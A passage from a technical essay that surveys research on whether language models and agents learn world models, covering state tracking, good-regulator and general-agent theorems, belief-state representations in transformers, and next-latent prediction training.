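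In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined language models that had learned to track rearranged objects. They report that models of various sizes and designs consistently learned one of two algorithms. One is the associative scan, which combines neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer stretches from layer to layer. The other first uses the partial shortcut from the cups example to work out whether the whole sequence is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses a scan to choose among the rest. Models that used only the scan tended to learn faster and handle longer sequences better. Training a model on a related task first could push it towards either algorithm.

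Neither algorithm follows the cups move by move. Halfway through a scan, a vector may hold the combined effect of lines 5 to 8, which isn't the order of the cups at any moment. The model still reaches the correct final state by using a rule for combining changes, so it is much more than a lookup table. This satisfies most of the strongest claim about world models, but the model doesn't store the successive positions of the cups one after another.

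### Models that read in order

Whether a recurrent model can track state better than a transformer depends on how it updates its memory. State-space models such as Mamba were meant to combine a recurrent memory with fast parallel training. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that these models are confined to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, just as transformers are. At each step, Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number and adds a term that depends on the new token. Because the entries don't mix, the order of the multiplications doesn't affect their product, unlike the order of the moves with the cups, so $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can do them all at once.

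In experiments, both transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences of rearrangements got longer. A simple recurrent network didn't, and neither did a state-space model altered so that each token determined how the entries of its state mixed.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, allows this kind of mixing. Leaving out its gate and anything newly written to memory, each step multiplies the state by

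$$\mathbf{I} - \beta\,\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{\top}$$

where the token determines the direction $\mathbf{k}$, of length 1, and the strength $\beta$. Suppose two entries of the state are 3 and 7, and $\mathbf{k}$ points along the difference between them. With $\beta = 2$, the update swaps them, giving 7 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, it replaces both with their average, 5, and the model can no longer tell which was which. If $\beta$ can go up to 2, this design can imitate every finite automaton, even with numbers of fixed precision.

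That result doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution. The StateBench benchmark tests whether it does, using four kinds of change to a program's variables in sequences of up to 64,000 changes.

| Kind of change | Example | Recurrent models trained on the task | Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Work on longer sequences than in training | Good |
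| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | Work on longer sequences | Good |
| Updated from its old value | x = x + 5 | Work on longer sequences | Much worse as sequences get longer |
| Swapped with another variable | (x, y) = (y, x) | Work on somewhat longer sequences | Much worse, near zero on the hardest problems |

(The variables can take only a limited number of values, so the additions wrap around, as on a clock.)

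Transformers trained on the same data did worse than the recurrent models. They failed on longer sequences even when each variable was set only once, and they didn't learn the swaps even at the lengths they had trained on. The models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied did learn to track rearrangements, so the failure on swaps isn't true of transformers in general. The failure on variables that never change is harder to explain with circuit theory, because finding such a value takes only a lookup.

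### Writing the state down

A model can avoid the limit on its layers by writing intermediate steps, because the number of steps it can compute in sequence then grows with the length of the text it writes. If it writes the order of the cups after every line, each new order depends only on the previous order and the next line. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations of an order and a rearrangement, and a network with a fixed number of layers can handle them however long the list is. In a 2023 paper on chain of thought, the practice of writing out reasoning before an answer, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to simulate any finite automaton.

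*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that a model can learn to do this when training rewards the final answer alone, but only with the right training data.

When a network writes out its intermediate steps, it no longer needs to hold the state internally over a long stretch, because the text records it. The network still needs the rule for getting from one state to the next, and checking only whether it can keep a long record internally would miss that rule.

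In ordinary next-token training, a model can't write out its own intermediate steps, because it has to predict the words already in the text. Most text on the internet gives results without the steps that led to them. If a ledger lists two hundred transactions and then a balance, the model has to compute the balance within its fixed number of layers or incur a higher loss. If the writer included running totals, the state is in the text, and the model can copy most of what it needs.

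### When tracking is unavoidable

A predictor has to track a state to reach a low loss if the next token often depends on that state, the state has changed many times since the text last revealed it, and no surface cue reveals the answer.

In the cups example, meeting one of the first two conditions makes it harder to meet the other. Suppose every text starts with the cups in the order ABCDE, lists some rearrangements, and ends with the final order.

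| Rearrangements | Rows in a table of every possible list | Loss from ignoring the state, per rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,400 | 3.45 bits |
| 10 | About $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.69 bits |
| 1,000 | About $10^{2079}$ | 0.007 bits |

With two rearrangements, a network could memorise every case. With a thousand, memorising is impossible, but the loss is spread over so much text that training might not remove it. With around ten, the loss is large and no table could remove it, so a network has to combine the rearrangements. State tracking is therefore compatible with the theorem of Sharan and colleagues about short memories, because a window of ten lines contains all the information the predictor needs, but the predictor still has to work out the result from it.

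Surface cues can let a predictor do better than chance without tracking state. Suppose each parity text has twenty bits, and each bit is a one only 1 per cent of the time. The answer is then "even" in 83 per cent of texts, mostly because the text contains no ones. A predictor that ignores the text and always gives "even" a probability of 0.83 loses an average of 0.65 bits per answer instead of 1.

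Ordinary prose is full of such cues. Writers remind readers who is in the room, and most changes in a story overwrite what came before. The last place Anna went is usually where she is, and an attention head can look that up. Records of board games come closer to meeting the conditions, because the legal moves at each turn depend on the position. Computer code does too, because a value can pass through many variables before the program prints it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* argues that many tasks involving real source code need more state tracking than current language models can do.

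## World models derived from successful action

The arguments so far are about systems that predict well. Another family of theorems concludes that a system that acts well must have a model of whatever it acts on.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby proved the oldest of these theorems in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes steady, as a thermostat does. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it minimized the entropy of the outcomes, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

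Suppose that, in some state, a regulator's actions sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. If it always produced whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and so have lower entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still vary between actions that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator takes only one action in each state.

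Conant and Ashby use the word "model" loosely, for the resulting map from states to actions. By their definition, a heater's rule of turning on when it's cold outside and off when it's mild is a model of the weather, though it contains nothing about how often it's cold or what tomorrow will be like. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copied the state would count too. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state exactly, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth shows how to drop that assumption, but the result is only that the best regulator is equivalent to one that first estimates the state and then acts on the estimate, not that it actually makes the estimate.

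Another critical essay, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial-life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model.

Wentworth's own version comes closer to the slogan. The regulator receives some data and stores what it needs before a second input determines its task. If the tasks are so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would require different actions in at least one task, and the regulator stores as little as possible, then what it stores must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given the data. This is a belief state, derived from action instead of prediction. But as with causal states, the regulator has to store exactly this only if memory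 is scarce.

### Two harbours with the same log

Acting well can require knowledge that predicting well doesn't, such as whether the harbour lamp guides the boats or follows them. Suppose the log shows these combinations on the following fractions of nights:

| | Boats stay in | Boats go out |
|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Green lamp | 0.07 | 0.63 |

In one harbour the keeper chooses the lamp's colour and the captains respond to it, so the causal graph is lamp → boats. The lamp is red with probability 0.3, and the boats stay in with probability 0.9 if it's red and 0.1 if it's green. In another harbour the captains decide first and the keeper tries to match the lamp to what they do, so the graph is boats → lamp. The boats stay in with probability 0.34, and the lamp is red with probability 0.79 if they stay in and 0.05 if they go out. Apart from rounding, multiplying these probabilities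 gives each combination of lamp colour and boat movement the same probability in both harbours.

Now someone sets the lamp to red by hand, which researchers write as do(red):

$$P(\text{in} \mid \text{do(red)}) = 0.9 \ \text{ if lamp → boats} \qquad P(\text{in} \mid \text{do(red)}) = 0.34 \ \text{ if boats → lamp}$$

In the second harbour the captains have already decided, so changing the lamp doesn't affect what they do. But someone who only reads in the log that the lamp was red should give "in" a probability of 0.9 in both harbours.

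Human text also includes reports of interventions, since people write a great deal about experiments, repairs and pranks. An entry might say that the keeper's nephew turned the lamp red as a joke and the boats went out anyway. A predictor of many such entries would do better if it learned which way the influence runs. The example therefore shows that a predictor can do without causal knowledge for some texts, but it doesn't show that text never provides such knowledge.

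### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs this causal knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment. Suppose a merchant at the harbour bets at even odds on whether the boats will stay in. She can't see the lamp, but she always hears about any interference. If someone has fixed the lamp at red, she should bet that the boats will stay in at the first harbour and go out at the second, so she must know which harbour she is in to bet well in such cases.

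We can also work out the probabilities from her bets. Suppose someone fixes the lamp at red with probability $q$ and otherwise sends all the boats out. In the first harbour the boats stay in with probability $0.9q$, so the best bet switches from "out" to "in" when $q$ passes 5/9. Dividing 0.5 by 5/9 recovers the 0.9.

Richens and Everitt generalise this method. Their theorem covers almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment but decisions don't affect it. The optimal decisions under all such mixtures of interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never observes. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links.

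Prediction counts as a task of this kind, so the theorem could apply to a language model. But the model would have to predict well under all those interventions, and it is trained only on text as people wrote it. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model, or adapt to changes that require one, if its training data don't distinguish between the possible causes.

### Offering an agent a choice of goals

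*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $P$. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities. Saying that an agent has such an estimate is close to the strongest claim about world models.

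A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

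Suppose turning a stiff handle opens a door 70 per cent of the time. A robot can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can press a red button, then turn the handle ten times, and succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times. Or it can press a blue button, then turn the handle ten times, and succeed if the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it should pick the option more likely to succeed, and its first press shows which one it picked.

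| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ (red) | Chance of more than $k$ (blue) | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The best choice switches at $k$ = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick any option at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model. Richens and colleagues prove that each estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

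$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{P(1-P)}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

Ten turns of the handle make a goal of depth 21, because the button counts as one sub-goal and each turn adds two (taking the action and getting the outcome). With $\delta$ = 0.5, the bound for the door is 0.20. With a thousand turns, it falls to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model encoded in its choices if it handles deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the bound with a thousand turns is 0.0014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible.

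Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The average error of the recovered model was still low, however, and fell at about the rate expected from the theorem.

The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. A robot that only has the goal of having the door open at the next step needs to know that turning the handle is more likely to work than pushing. That could be true whether turning the handle works 70 per cent of the time or 40. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals puts no useful limit on any transition probability.

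Comparing a language model to a myopic agent is misleading, even though next-token prediction may look myopic too. A myopic agent reveals only its preferred action, whereas a language model outputs probabilities for the next token. Those probabilities are its transition rule for text, so nobody needs a special procedure to recover it. The question is whether the model also has a transition rule for the world the text describes.

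### Models of part of the world

Assuming a single maximum failure rate for every goal is demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent uses only the current state and the goal to choose its actions, and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which the agent fails more often.

They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability $P$. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is below 0.5, the error is at most

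$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For $n$ = 100, Lu and colleagues put the earlier bound at 5.3 percentage points and their own at 0.67. But the second term in their bound doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. With $\delta$ = 0.2 and $P$ = 0.7, their bound never falls below 0.07, so for very deep goals the earlier bound is tighter.

Their method also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to check where the agent is competent. It can therefore show that an agent's behaviour fits a known part of the world, but it can't reveal an unknown part. Lu and colleagues explain that behaviour alone isn't enough because, if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. An observer can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right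 one.

In a 625-cell maze, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the check. They often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. Because these agents planned with an explicit model estimated from random walks, the experiment tests whether the method finds the accurate parts of a model, not whether an agent built without a model learns one.

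### Recoverable from behaviour or stored inside

Suppose the robot's entire program for the door is a table with a row for each $k$ from 0 to 10, with "blue" in the first seven rows and "red" in the rest. Anyone can work out the 70 per cent from this table, but no row contains it, and the robot never simulates a door. The world model can therefore be recovered from the robot's behaviour even though it is not part of the robot.

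Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it. But they argue that the model must be encoded in a network's activations, because the activations determine the policy. I think that's true only in a loose sense. The estimate of each probability in the model comes from comparing the agent's responses to many different goals. Each response comes from a separate run of the network, so no single set of activations has to contain that probability.

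A lookup table isn't practical for an agent that can handle every goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent that succeeds at them needs something more compact, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. But this argument assumes limited memory, and the theorem's proof needs only a small family of goals, which a table could cover.

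Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that can't see the whole state. For the goals in that proof, moving at random after the first action is optimal, so the agent only has to work out which option is likelier. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all.

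In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract a model of the environment from an agent's value function, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. In a maze with one goal, the values show how far each cell is from the goal, but not which of two equally distant cells a move leads to. Adding a second goal that is nearer to one of those cells makes it possible to tell. For finite environments with random transitions, their guarantee of recovering the model requires at least as many goals as states, but fewer can be enough in practice. They trained a simulated robot arm on four position goals, without giving it an explicit model, then extracted one from its values. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the arm had never been trained to do. This is good evidence that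 the values contained general information about how the arm moves, but the extraction algorithm turned that information into a model, and the agent may never do so itself.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a claim about storage. The paper's agent is not told which of several environments it is in. If two mazes contain an identical junction, but the agent should go left in one and right in the other, an agent that does well in both must reach the junction with different memories. Decoding the environment's transition rules from memory requires the further assumption that the memory is enough to predict the best achievable results on a range of test goals. The memory can also be a complete copy of the history, much like the text in a transformer's context window.

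### Language models trained to act

Reinforcement learning can bring a language model closer to the conditions of these theorems. If developers reward it for fixing programs, for example, the prompt contains a goal and the model's outputs change files. If the model succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks in one environment, the argument of Richens and colleagues applies to that environment. Cifuentes's extension is relevant because language models usually choose tokens at random and have access to only part of their surroundings. The theorem of Yamin and colleagues would apply to a model that has to work out which of several computer systems it is using. The method of Letcher and colleagues requires value estimates for many goals, which token probabilities don't provide.

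The fit is imperfect because deleting a file with no backup violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, and because success at one narrow kind of task isn't enough. Even a complete transition model might not settle the question about the lamp and the boats. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change within the same time step, the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

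None of these results applies to a model just because it was trained to predict the next token. The next token in the training document is fixed whatever the model predicts, so the model gets no feedback on what its own choices would have led to. The loss rewards predicting what a writer wrote, including mistakes, rather than achieving a goal. A model trained only on text may still become competent at achieving many goals, because people write down many plans and their results. The theorems would then apply to it too, because they depend on an agent's competence, however it was acquired. But someone would have to test that competence directly, since a low loss doesn't guarantee it.

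## From required information to internal representation

According to premise 4, a network internally represents whatever its predictions depend on. A recurrent network with a small memory has to carry forward a summary of the past, but a transformer can look back at the text itself, which is already a sufficient statistic. If its context window holds a thousand entries from the harbour log, it can leave them as they are and look up the latest one each time. Information theory therefore doesn't require it to compress the text.

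### A perfect predictor without a belief state

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state as any vector from which some procedure could sample the whole rest of the text with the right probabilities. This is broader than a list of probabilities for hidden states, because any encoding of the information counts. The paper proves that a perfect next-token predictor can lack such a vector at its output, and describes this as already well known. In its example, the only possible texts are ACA and BCB, which are equally common. The predictor computes two numbers from the text so far and bases its prediction on them.

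| Text so far | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | A or B, each 1/2 |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The loss is as low as possible, at one bit for the first letter and zero after that. But the vector is the same after "A" as after "B", so from that vector alone, one could tell that C comes next but not which letter follows C.

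A transformer can work like this because the first letter is still available when it becomes useful. After the C, an attention head can copy it from its earlier position. Attention in each layer reads the vectors that enter that layer, so no later position reads the last layer's output. Only the step that produces the next-token probabilities uses that output, so the loss does not directly reward storing information there that this step doesn't need.

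The lower layers don't have to hold a belief state at every position either. Suppose the two texts are ACDA and BCDB. At the C, the prediction is D in both cases, so no layer at that position needs to represent the first letter. At the D, attention can retrieve that letter from the first position.

Even a model that predicts several tokens at once may not have to distinguish between beginnings with different continuations. Hu and colleagues' second example has four equally common texts, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S. In both cases, each letter taken separately is equally likely to be A or B, so a model that predicts them separately can use the same vector after D and after S.

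These proofs establish what a perfect transformer could get away with. Whether training produces transformers like that is an empirical question.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers on text from mess3, the process with three hidden states and uncountably many causal states. The hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step. In each state, one of the three tokens has probability 0.77 and the other two have probability 0.11 each.

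A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and plotting the beliefs for all possible texts gives a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's final vectors to the correct beliefs, and the mapped vectors formed the same fractal. It was blurred early in training and became sharper as the loss fell. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts before fitting, every point landed at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method doesn't produce the fractal by itself. A map fitted on a fifth of the data worked about as well on the rest.

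Mess3 is a weak test of premise 4 because each belief can be calculated directly from the next-token probabilities. If the first token has a probability of 0.5, the belief in the first state must be (0.5 − 0.114)/(0.773 − 0.114), or 0.59. A perfect predictor's final vector encodes the next-token probabilities in some form, so it also encodes the beliefs.

Their other process, RRXOR, is much more informative. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This is Hu and colleagues' second example in different symbols, since the third bit repeats the second when the first is 0 and is the opposite of the second when the first is 1. A predictor has 36 possible belief states, including those in which its position in the cycle is still uncertain, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities.

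Shai and colleagues couldn't recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the last, but they could after joining the vectors from all the layers at a position. Distances between belief states in this joined representation matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was 0.31. So the network computed distinctions that its next prediction didn't need, and it dropped some of them before the last layer, where nothing would have used them.

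The network didn't have to represent the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without doing so. Their result therefore supports the weakest sense of "requires", in which training happens to produce a world model although other solutions exist. The result also concerns only states, and they say they didn't test whether the network has a mechanism for Bayesian updating.

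### Separate beliefs about separate things

As beliefs cover more things, they soon become too large to store as a single list of probabilities. Suppose two people are each in one of three moods. There are nine combinations, so a full belief about both takes eight numbers, with the ninth fixed because the probabilities sum to one. If learning one person's mood wouldn't change the belief about the other's, two numbers per person are enough, and multiplying the probabilities of the two moods gives the probability of any combination.

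Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief or several separate ones. They ran five small processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the token to show that it had parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs in only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's vectors. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles, so changing the belief about one process would barely affect the others. A network with a residual stream of 480 numbers, enough to hold the joint belief, gave similar results, so a shortage of room doesn't explain the finding.

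They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the observer's beliefs about the five processes become linked, and storing them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavier noise, the representations later expanded and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. Training thus seems to push networks towards separate beliefs, at least for a while, even when this makes predictions worse. Older recurrent networks showed some of the same tendency.

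As with mess3, though, each belief in these processes corresponds to exactly one distribution over the next output. The experiments show how the networks arrange predictive information, but not that they store more of it than predicting the next token requires.

In the experiments of Ehrlich and colleagues, the parts interact. Two simple agents take turns, and each one's output is the other's input. The final vectors of a transformer trained on their exchanges encoded a separate belief about each agent, which linear probes recovered with an R² of at least 0.992. As a baseline, probes on an untrained network reached at least 0.83 when the agents swapped roles. The texts were only eight tokens long, and even an untrained network evidently passes on enough of them for a linear map to estimate the beliefs fairly well.

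The interventions are better evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different text, left the belief about the other agent unchanged, and compared the new prediction with an ideal predictor's output for that mixture of beliefs. In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between no effect and an exact match. When they moved the belief only half-way towards its replacement, the prediction also moved half-way.

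It failed when one of the agents was the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the two-state process whose optimal predictor needs an endless counter.

| Agents, in order of acting | Belief edited | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3, then Simple Nonunifilar Source | Mess3 | 74% |
| Mess3, then Simple Nonunifilar Source | Simple Nonunifilar Source | 90% |
| Simple Nonunifilar Source, then mess3 | Simple Nonunifilar Source | 69% |
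| Simple Nonunifilar Source, then mess3 | Mess3 | −41% |

The negative figure means that the edit moved the prediction further from the target. No other combination fell below 96 per cent. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know the reason, and overlap between the directions for the two agents doesn't explain it.

They also report that edits along the probes' own directions didn't work well. The probes sometimes picked out minor directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output, so they had to fit a second map, from beliefs to vectors. This illustrates the earlier warning that a successful probe doesn't show what a network uses. And since the edits were to the last layer, which affects only the next prediction, they don't show that the network carries a belief forward from one token to the next.

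Hiding one agent's outputs increased the number of dimensions needed to represent an observer's beliefs. An observer who sees both agents can keep two separate beliefs, which varied in about 8 dimensions in one family of processes. An observer who sees only one agent has less information but needs about 22 dimensions, because uncertainty about what the hidden agent did links the two beliefs. The trained networks changed in the same direction, from an average of 16 dimensions to 27 or 28. This increase is hard to explain if the networks had only memorised recent tokens, since there are fewer tokens to memorise when one agent's outputs are hidden.

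### Language models

It is still a conjecture that large models trained on ordinary text represent belief states, and nobody can test it directly because nobody can calculate the true beliefs. A list with a probability for every hidden state wouldn't fit in any network. Lufkin and colleagues' estimate for books implied at least $2^{1282}$ hidden states, while the largest Llama 3 model has vectors of 16,384 numbers. Factoring the belief into separate beliefs about separate facts could take far fewer numbers. If the hidden states were the combinations of 1,282 yes-or-no facts, and the facts were independent of each other given the text, 1,282 probabilities would be enough. In their 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues call it "plausible" that large models factor their beliefs too.

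*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gets closer to real text by hiding a known variable in it. A language model wrote ordinary prose while a hidden variable with eight values nudged its activations. The values formed a ring, and at each token the variable had a 5 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring value. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then trained on the prose alone. A linear probe of this transformer recovered the ideal beliefs about the variable with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess was right 58 per cent of the time, whereas an ideal observer with full access to the first model would be right 76 per cent of the time.

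Most of this doesn't depend on a rule for how the variable moves. A second transformer, trained on prose in which the variable could jump to any other value, reached 0.41 on the same test documents. The remaining 0.08 may come from learning the ring, since the difference disappeared in the part of each document before the variable first moved, where a transition rule doesn't help. So there is some sign, though a small one, that the first transformer learned a rule as well as a state.

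In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models had probably never trained on them. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Editing the beliefs also changed the predictions roughly as it should, and swapping in an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse.

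This is the strongest evidence so far that belief states aren't limited to toy networks, but there are reasons for caution. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and a quarter of these processes were versions of mess3, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are interchangeable. On a typical process, their main example, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted only about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters, and such a rule needs no running belief. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better on some processes than a rule that uses one letter. The intermediate layers did seem to contain more information than the final output used, because readouts trained separately for each layer were more accurate than that output for most combinations of model and process.

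The experiment also used long strings of the letters F, Q and V. A model that can track a hidden state in those strings might track a character's motives in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Training for belief states

A different training objective might guarantee a belief state even if next-token prediction doesn't. Hu and colleagues add a second network that reads the end of the text backwards. The model has to use the vector for the beginning and the vector for the end to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it does this perfectly, the vector for the beginning must be a belief state, because even with no ending given, the model can use it to get the probabilities for the last token of the text, then for the one before that, and so on back to the beginning it was given.

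The method is expensive. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that it trained at less than a third of the speed of an ordinary transformer. Their alternative adds a small network $f$ that predicts the transformer's next final vector from the current one and the next token:

$$h_{t+1} \approx f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

If this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, $h_t$ must be a belief state, because one can read the next-token probabilities from $h_t$, pick a token, use $f$ to get $h_{t+1}$, and continue to the end without looking at the text again. The training thus builds in the condition that Shalizi and Shalizi gave for a sufficient statistic. This condition rules out the predictor for ACA and BCB, because $f$ would have to turn the same vector and the same C into (1, −1) in one text and (1, 1) in the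 other.

The theorem guarantees that the vector is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. A vector that encoded the entire text would also meet its conditions, since adding a token to a text is an easy update. Only the limited size of the vector and the difficulty of learning $f$ make a summary more likely than a full copy.

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for random taxi routes through Manhattan. They compared the new objective with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several future tokens.

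| | Ordinary | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that are legal turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the final vectors | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

All three models always chose a legal next turn, but the dimension of their vectors differed by a factor of three. Accurate next-token prediction therefore didn't determine much of the internal representation, as Hu and colleagues' theorem allows. The map learned through next-latent prediction was still imperfect. The model continued differently in 29 per cent of cases where two routes led to the same junction and had the same destination. Multi-token prediction brought most of the same benefits, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will form belief states.

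On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, next-latent prediction raised accuracy to 58.7 per cent, from 33.1 per cent with ordinary training. Multi-token prediction again came close, at 57.3 per cent, but only when it predicted eight tokens ahead. When both methods predicted one token ahead, multi-token prediction reached 39.2 per cent and next-latent prediction reached 54.8 per cent.

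The gains on ordinary language were much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best next-latent model averaged 59.21 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.82 for ordinary training, but its loss on web text was about 0.03 nats per token higher. Perhaps ordinary training already captures most of what these tests require, or models of this size are too small to benefit. The small network can also draft several tokens ahead for the transformer to check, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster. The transformer often accepted drafts longer than any the small network had trained on, so the vectors seem to carry information about more than the next token or two.

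In another test, the models had to track even permutations of five objects, a version of the cups problem. A two-layer transformer trained on lists of 12 permutations failed on lists of 36, with or without the new objective. But the small network was more than 95 per cent accurate on the longer lists when it was given only the transformer's first vector and updated that vector on its own. It had learned a rule for getting from one state to the next that worked well beyond the training length, even though its training targets came from the transformer that failed on the longer lists.

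## How trained networks depart from the ideal predictor

All perfect predictors of a text give the same probabilities, but trained networks are never perfect, and very different networks can come equally close to perfect prediction. A network's loss therefore doesn't show which rules it has learned.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied this gap in worlds that a finite automaton can describe, such as a board game or a street map. They count a model as recovering such a world if it gives positive probability to exactly the sequences the automaton allows. They prove that a model does this if and only if, after every legal sequence, it is right about which tokens can come next. This is because a sequence is legal when each of its tokens is legal after the ones before it.

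The proof needs the model to be right every time, but a model can be right nearly every time while ignoring the state of the world. In a game that Vafa and colleagues call cumulative Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 disks, and a model always gives every column a probability of 1/7. This model ignores the board, but it makes an error only when a column is full. A column can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent. If the players are equally likely to choose any open column, ignoring the board adds only about 0.001 nats to the loss, averaged over all boards.

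### The streets of Manhattan

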